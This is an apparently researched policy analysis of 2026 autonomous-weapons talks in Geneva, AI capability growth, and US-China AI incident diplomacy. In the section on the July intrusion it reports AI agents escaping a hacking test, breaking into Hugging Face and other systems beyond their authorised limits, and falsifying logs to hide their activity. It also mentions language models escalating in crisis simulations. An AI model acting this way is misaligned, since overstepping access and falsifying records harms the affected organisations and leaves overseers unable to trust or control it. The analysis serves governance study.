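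Türkiye accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. That understanding also made it easier for the United States, Russia and India to accept the elements. Their agreement is evidence that rivals can settle technical language early, but not that they will accept it as legally binding.

### The review conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva on 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted those negotiations to last one year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that the experts had already identified the elements of a treaty and that governments should act before the weapons became entrenched.

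On the first day of the 2026 conference, Russia objected to the participation of the European Union and campaign groups as observers, which forced the members to talk informally. Russia had done the same in November 2024, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). In 2025 the members had avoided such a dispute by cutting their annual meeting to 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on the Thursday of the 2026 conference Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The members had met to formally review the convention but never did so.

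They reached a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The instrument will cover how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Its legal form remains open. The group is to recommend one in 2028, and a binding protocol is among the options.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, therefore overstates the result when it says the members agreed to open formal negotiations. The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, because the group must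 now produce an instrument instead of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", according to A News.

### Who blocked a binding mandate

Press accounts agree that Russia opposed a mandate for a binding treaty but differ on the role of other countries. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and blamed Russia most for obstruction. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report from Antena 3, says diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith, while the American delegation had looked for a compromise. These accounts are compatible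 if Russia did most of the delaying and the United States opposed binding rules but wanted some agreement.

Europe's position is less clear. Antena 3 first says that European and NATO states supported or would accept a new protocol, then lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the opponents of binding law. The Insider, a Russian news site that also relays the Guardian's reporting, says that these four, with South Korea and Japan, wanted only a political document. The countries' own statements in September show that their positions differed. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever everyone could accept. At the conference it promoted combining binding and non-binding rules. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not say whether it should lead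 to a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, and the Guardian counted more than 100. The consensus rule makes it hard to know how firm any of these positions were. Since Russia's objection was enough to stop a binding mandate, other governments could support one without expecting to be held to it, or keep quiet about their own doubts. Antena 3, for example, listed China among the states open to a protocol. But in 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons nobody could stop once launched, so a protocol on its terms might restrict very little.

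### The case for a protocol and the case against

The Red Cross's legal director, Cordula Droege, wants a treaty to set red lines for autonomous weapons, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable systems and those that select and attack people directly, and to restrict the others. The Red Cross argues that soldiers can't follow the rules protecting civilians if they can't predict or limit what a weapon will do. Austria adds that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way.

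Russia replies that existing law already applies in full and that it sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It also says autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. India does not want rules that hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

The United States wants the experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies, through more meetings each year, smaller technical groups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the conference it suggested spending five years on this. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch answered that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, as they did for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. But the effects of cluster munitions were already well known, and that process went ahead without the United States, Russia or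 China.

Some of the technical questions are real. France, which could accept negotiations, named several that the September text leaves open, including how to review a weapon after it is modified and how far a system may change the limits of its own mission. The United States also listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished work, which weakens its case for relying on existing law and national reviews. Thirty days of meetings in three years is not much, and a government that considers the subject urgent could support longer sessions whatever legal form it prefers.

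### Why the laser ban was not repeated

In 1995 the same convention produced the protocol on blinding lasers, also by consensus, within about two years of the start of official talks. Its members tightened the rules on landmines in 1996 and adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war in 2003, but they have not restricted another weapon since. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, is therefore nearly right that the convention has adopted no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. The blinding lasers protocol shows that the consensus rule makes early agreement difficult but not impossible, so the different result on autonomous weapons needs a further explanation.

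| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Small; armies kept their other lasers | Large, especially where jamming cuts radio links |
| Definition | Designed specifically to blind permanently | Capable of choosing and attacking targets |
| Use in war | None known | Partly autonomous drones in Ukraine |
| Evidence of harm | Doctors could describe the injury exactly | Hard to tell what the machine decided |
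| United States | Dropped its opposition shortly before adoption | Opposed a binding mandate |

Military value probably mattered most. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Some drones now have what soldiers call a "last-mile" capability, in which AI takes over for the final approach, so jamming no longer protects the target. No army had a comparably strong reason to want blinding lasers.

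The laser protocol could define its weapon by purpose, but that would not work for autonomous weapons because a manufacturer could describe almost any system as having some other main function. The expert group's definition avoids that problem but covers far more equipment. Governments may fear that it will cover weapons they already own, which would give them a reason to accept a broad definition only if the rules attached to it are weak.

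A government may stay open to limits on autonomous weapons even after using them in battle. Ukraine's army depends heavily on drones, yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, counts the country among those that supported a protocol or would allow one. One reason may be that most of the proposals would probably still permit a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to a target chosen by an operator. Of the two bans the Red Cross proposes, the one on unpredictable weapons resembles the early agreements that succeeded, because few commanders want a weapon they cannot predict. The ban on weapons that select people as targets would be much harder to accept, because foot soldiers are a main target in Ukraine.

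Campaigners also lack the kind of medical evidence they had in 1995. A News notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. If a machine wrongly selects a group of civilians, outsiders may see only another drone strike. An autonomous weapon may already have killed ten people without anyone being able to prove it. Ten deaths are enough to count as large harm under the coding rule used earlier for arms control agreements.

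### A treaty outside the convention

Supporters of a treaty could give up on consensus. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent process in 2021, like those for landmines and cluster munitions, and Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another possible forum. Either could adopt a treaty by vote. Panama has suggested a third route, Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would prevent a single government from blocking the start of negotiations. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way governments adopted the original convention, by consensus.

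A vote would allow stronger rules and a firm deadline. It would also show which governments are willing to be bound, since they could no longer rely on Russia to stop the treaty.

Russia, the United States, Israel and India would probably not join a treaty negotiated outside the convention. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules, but it warned in September against moving them out of the convention, which brings together states with different security interests. South Korea feared that separate efforts would produce competing rules. The absences would matter more than they did with landmines. The countries that left the landmine ban because they feared Russia would be unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia kept them. A treaty without the main producers might still influence their allies and make some uses shameful, as campaigners say the ban on cluster munitions has done.

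Governments have also combined the two methods, drafting a text by consensus and then putting it to a vote. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. If the expert group produces a good text by 2028 and only a few governments object, supporters could do the same. This seems a better plan than leaving now, because the United States would have helped to write the text and might find it harder to reject. It would work less well if the objectors weakened the text first, as happened in September.

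### What would count as success by 2028

The strongest evidence for the anticipatory view would be a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, adopted by the end of 2028 and before any event recognised as a disaster caused by these weapons. The United States, Russia and China would all have to accept it, and at least one of them would have to change a weapon or a plan because of it. Judging by the positions of November 2026, this is unlikely.

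A binding protocol that only repeated existing law would show that the forum can produce a text, but not that states will restrain themselves early. A strong treaty without the main producers would show that many governments can act before a disaster, but it would not weaken the sceptics' claim about powerful states. A political document would be modest evidence for early agreement if governments changed their weapons because of it.

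Another extension in 2028, or no result, would be evidence against the anticipatory view, though weaker evidence than its critics might claim. One government can block agreement under consensus rules, so either outcome would be better evidence about the forum than about what most states were prepared to do. Supporters might also argue that the chance to act early had passed before 2026, once drones in Ukraine had shown the military value of autonomy. That is plausible, but governments had been discussing these weapons since 2013 and did not use that chance.

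A binding agreement might also come only after an accident that alarmed both Washington and Moscow. That would support the crisis view, and the elements of September 2026 would have been a draft of the agreement prepared in advance.

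## Whether AI leaves time to react

Two years is a short time to write an arms control agreement, but AI may change so much by 2028 that the autonomous-weapons text no longer fits it. Any agreement on advanced AI would face the same difficulty. AI may change a lot even in five months, the time between the Chernobyl disaster and the conventions of 1986.

### How far AI moves during a negotiation

The best-known measure of AI's speed comes from METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days (about three months) since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent trend show slightly slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government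 body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts it at roughly four months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then in *t* days it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. The table applies this to four timetables from arms control and nuclear safety:

| Time taken | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
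|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, 5 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| US-Soviet hotline, 8 months | 2.4 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 15 months | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| Autonomous-weapons mandate, 24 months | 13 | 64 | Almost 300 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 29 hours in five months and 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, in two years.

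These are extrapolations, and METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models had reached that level by May 2026, so this measure can no longer show whether the trend is continuing. The trend must also slow at some point, because over twelve years, the time governments spent negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would multiply the horizon by almost 70 billion.

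Task length doesn't measure danger either, so a 64-fold increase in the horizon would not make AI 64 times as dangerous. METR mostly uses software tasks, and a system that can write software alone for a month can't necessarily help anyone make a pathogen. A harmful task may be short, and the harm a system does also depends on what it can access, what safeguards it has and how many copies are running.

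A duty to report serious accidents would also survive this growth better than a limit set at a fixed level of capability, which could be out of date before it took effect. The duty would still apply as new kinds of systems appeared. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that the technology may advance while diplomats are still negotiating. They conclude that it may be too early for arms control on AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

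### The July intrusion and what followed

The incidents of 2026 partly test whether a shock makes governments move faster. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks online by themselves. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

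At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so they are closer to near misses and do not count as large harm under the coding rule used earlier for arms control agreements. They can show how governments react to a small shock, but not how governments would react to a disaster.

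The companies responded first. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and outside tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after further incidents. It then shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

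On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Anthropic made no such commitment on coordinating the pace, which would have required its competitors to agree. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

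Six days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The incidents did not cause all of these steps to the same extent:

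| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the incidents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | August and September | Direct | None |
| Amodei's proposals | 12 September | Partial | None |
| Security Council briefing | 23 September | Uncertain | None |
| US-China dialogue on AI | September | Partial; an earlier round took place in 2024 | None |
| US-China incident channel | 25 September | Probably strong | Political commitment |
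| White House accord | 29 September | Probable | None |

Even the pauses had more than one cause, since OpenAI had warned in early August that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Amodei was also worried that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and he would presumably have written about that even if the July intrusion hadn't happened.

The steps were quick, and all were voluntary. A company can stop its own training within days because nobody else has to agree, but it can restart just as easily. The lack of binding limits fits the view that governments accept them only after a severe shock. The support is weak, though, because people who think governments never accept such limits on a valuable technology would have predicted the same result.

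### A channel for AI incidents

The US-China agreement has the closest historical parallels. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in New York. The two governments had discussed AI risks before, in Geneva in May 2024, but the summer's events seem to have prompted the plan for an incident channel in good part. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), published before the leaders met, reported that Bessent had described an emergency hotline meant to help the two sides reach a common view of dangers such as runaway agents.

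President Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, with the next round due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). This was about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi spoke of keeping it under human control.

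The United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to agree on their 1963 hotline, but the agreement specified the equipment and even the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The US-China AI channel still lacks this kind of detail. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

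Specialists have suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent getting into websites in either country without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met Triolo's threshold if the target had been a Chinese platform, but it might not have met Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

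A Chinese commentary published by Wallstreetcn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, discusses many of the same issues. In it, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the US and Chinese governments first define a major risk, then settle which incidents they must report, how fast, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to do so. Yuyuan Tantian says that a policy window has opened.

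In 1986 governments could start from the IAEA's guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but nobody has written equivalent guidelines for AI. Both countries would also need to hear about incidents from their own companies, and Triolo thinks they would have to create domestic reporting systems before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

A reporting duty doesn't help until the company notices the problem. The July attack began on the 11th, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Washington might have spent those nine days denying responsibility in good faith. Even afterwards, it would have been hard to prove that nobody had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it was unclear how either government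 could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

### From September to December

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Those controls are legally binding, unlike anything the two governments have agreed on AI safety, but they protect the American lead and do not restrain American companies' own systems.

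Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole U.S.-China relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports. During the same visit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it".

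United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December. States took five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, and the same period after the July intrusion ends in mid-December.

The leaders planned to meet once more that month. Their armed forces already had two groups for avoiding accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that one, on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the other, on encounters at sea, in Shanghai later in the month. The AI dialogue, however, is part of the trade talks. A tariff official may be well suited to discussing testing standards, but a military officer is more likely to receive the first report of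 a suspected attack. If the channel stays with the trade officials, it will need a fast connection to the military groups.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship between the United States and China allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks the American lead has helped in one respect, because a president who feels confident of it can risk approving talks, but he still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

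### An unwritten promise about military AI

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describe two different rules. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and the other requires it only for starting a "major military operation". Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

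VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but not of weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

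Biden and Xi's 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is potentially much broader, but for now the evidence that it exists is mainly one side's account of a conversation. Because it continues a two-year-old idea, the incidents of 2026 probably did not produce it, though they may have made it easier to discuss.

Human involvement may not mean much in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain human. Those recommendations may be bad. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers asked language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tended to escalate, and most chose violent or nuclear options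 in rare cases. Those models are long out of date and simulations differ from real wars, but a later study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour.

### Agreements that could start soon

The easiest agreement for governments to adopt quickly would be one to notify each other of serious AI incidents. It would require little of either side, and they could model the notices on those in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which include the accident's time, place and likely cause. Exchanging testing methods would be almost as easy, although governments might withhold the tests that reveal the most about their own systems.

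Rules on what developers must do before releasing a system would go further. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, proposed such rules as the next subject for the US-China dialogue. Each country could enforce them at home without admitting foreign inspectors, but it would have to take the other's enforcement largely on trust.

Proposals to limit how powerful AI systems may become are much more ambitious. Finke starts from an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power a developer may use to train one system. A cap would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would still find better data and methods. If better methods let them get twice as much from the same computing power each year, for example, then after three years under an unchanged cap they would have gained as much as from an eightfold increase in computing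 power. The cap would therefore need regular review.

His main subject is how such an agreement should end, which he thinks other proposals have neglected. Governments may refuse to accept a limit if they cannot see how it will ever be lifted. Finke judges the possible conditions for relaxing it by four standards, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the danger really has fallen.
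- Respect for sovereignty, so that a state whose assessment changes has a way out.
- Verifiability, so that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent in earlier agreements.

An expiry date for restrictions on AI is easy to verify, but the danger may be as great on that day as before, and developers could spend the last months preparing to rush ahead. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but its members might weigh the risk of mass unemployment against the risk of catastrophe differently from the governments bound by their decision.

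Finke recommends that the limit apply for a fixed period and that a new organisation, founded at the start, then specify the conditions for safe development. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. If a non-member bought enough chips to catch up and began building a data centre, the members would be free to respond by the time it was finished.

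This design would be quicker to negotiate than one that settled every condition in advance. But like some prepared texts, it puts off the hardest question, and rivals in the new organisation would have to agree by a deadline on what counts as safe. Four months' notice of withdrawal also leaves the other members little time to respond. At the recent rate, the time horizon could double in that period, and a state preparing to leave could be ready to train a much larger system on the day its notice ended.

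Members would also have to check compliance with the cap, and checking individual AI systems would be harder still. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the sensor used under the 1987 treaty recognised banned missiles by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that experts would generally accept as proof. A cap on computing power avoids some of this difficulty because it limits something physical. However, Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres and that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

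Nuclear history also suggests that a proposal of this size can be taken seriously after a shock and still fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, one of which finds that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, proposing that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which another study in the review attributes to a fear that it would make American dominance permanent. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only later, when each could destroy the other.

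China might see a cap on AI in the same way if the United States were ahead when the cap took effect. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months, which is much smaller than the American nuclear lead of 1946 and may make a deal easier. But Hatz cites a model in which races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

A pause could give negotiators time, because the doubling depends on companies continuing to develop their systems. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have given them very little, even if every competitor had joined. A pause of several months by all the leading developers could give negotiators roughly as long as they took after Chernobyl, but the developers would need some way to check on one another, and governments would need a draft agreement ready at the start.

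### If the crisis teaches too little

A first large AI crisis might do too much damage for governments to learn from it, as a nuclear war over Cuba might have in 1962. But smaller accidents came first in 2026, and Liao told VOA that he expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

That forecast depends on the smaller accidents resembling the catastrophe, and on the catastrophe leaving governments able to reconsider. The July agents broke into a company's computers during a test. Fixing the weakness that allowed this would do little to protect against a biological weapon designed with AI or a false warning of a nuclear attack.

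An AI crisis might also lack the clear cause that earlier crises leading to reform had. Investigators would need to find out which system acted, whether a person had ordered it to, and why it behaved as it did. They may be able to identify the system from records but still be unable to reliably explain its behavior. In July the investigators had the developer's cooperation, which would be less likely after an attack on a foreign rival.

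Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. Developers could keep records that their agents can't alter, and governments could agree in advance who may examine those records after an incident. The United States and China could practise on an invented case, such as an American agent that shuts down a Chinese hospital by accident. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start a war or make one worse, and wants governments to do this work "before paying a terrible price".
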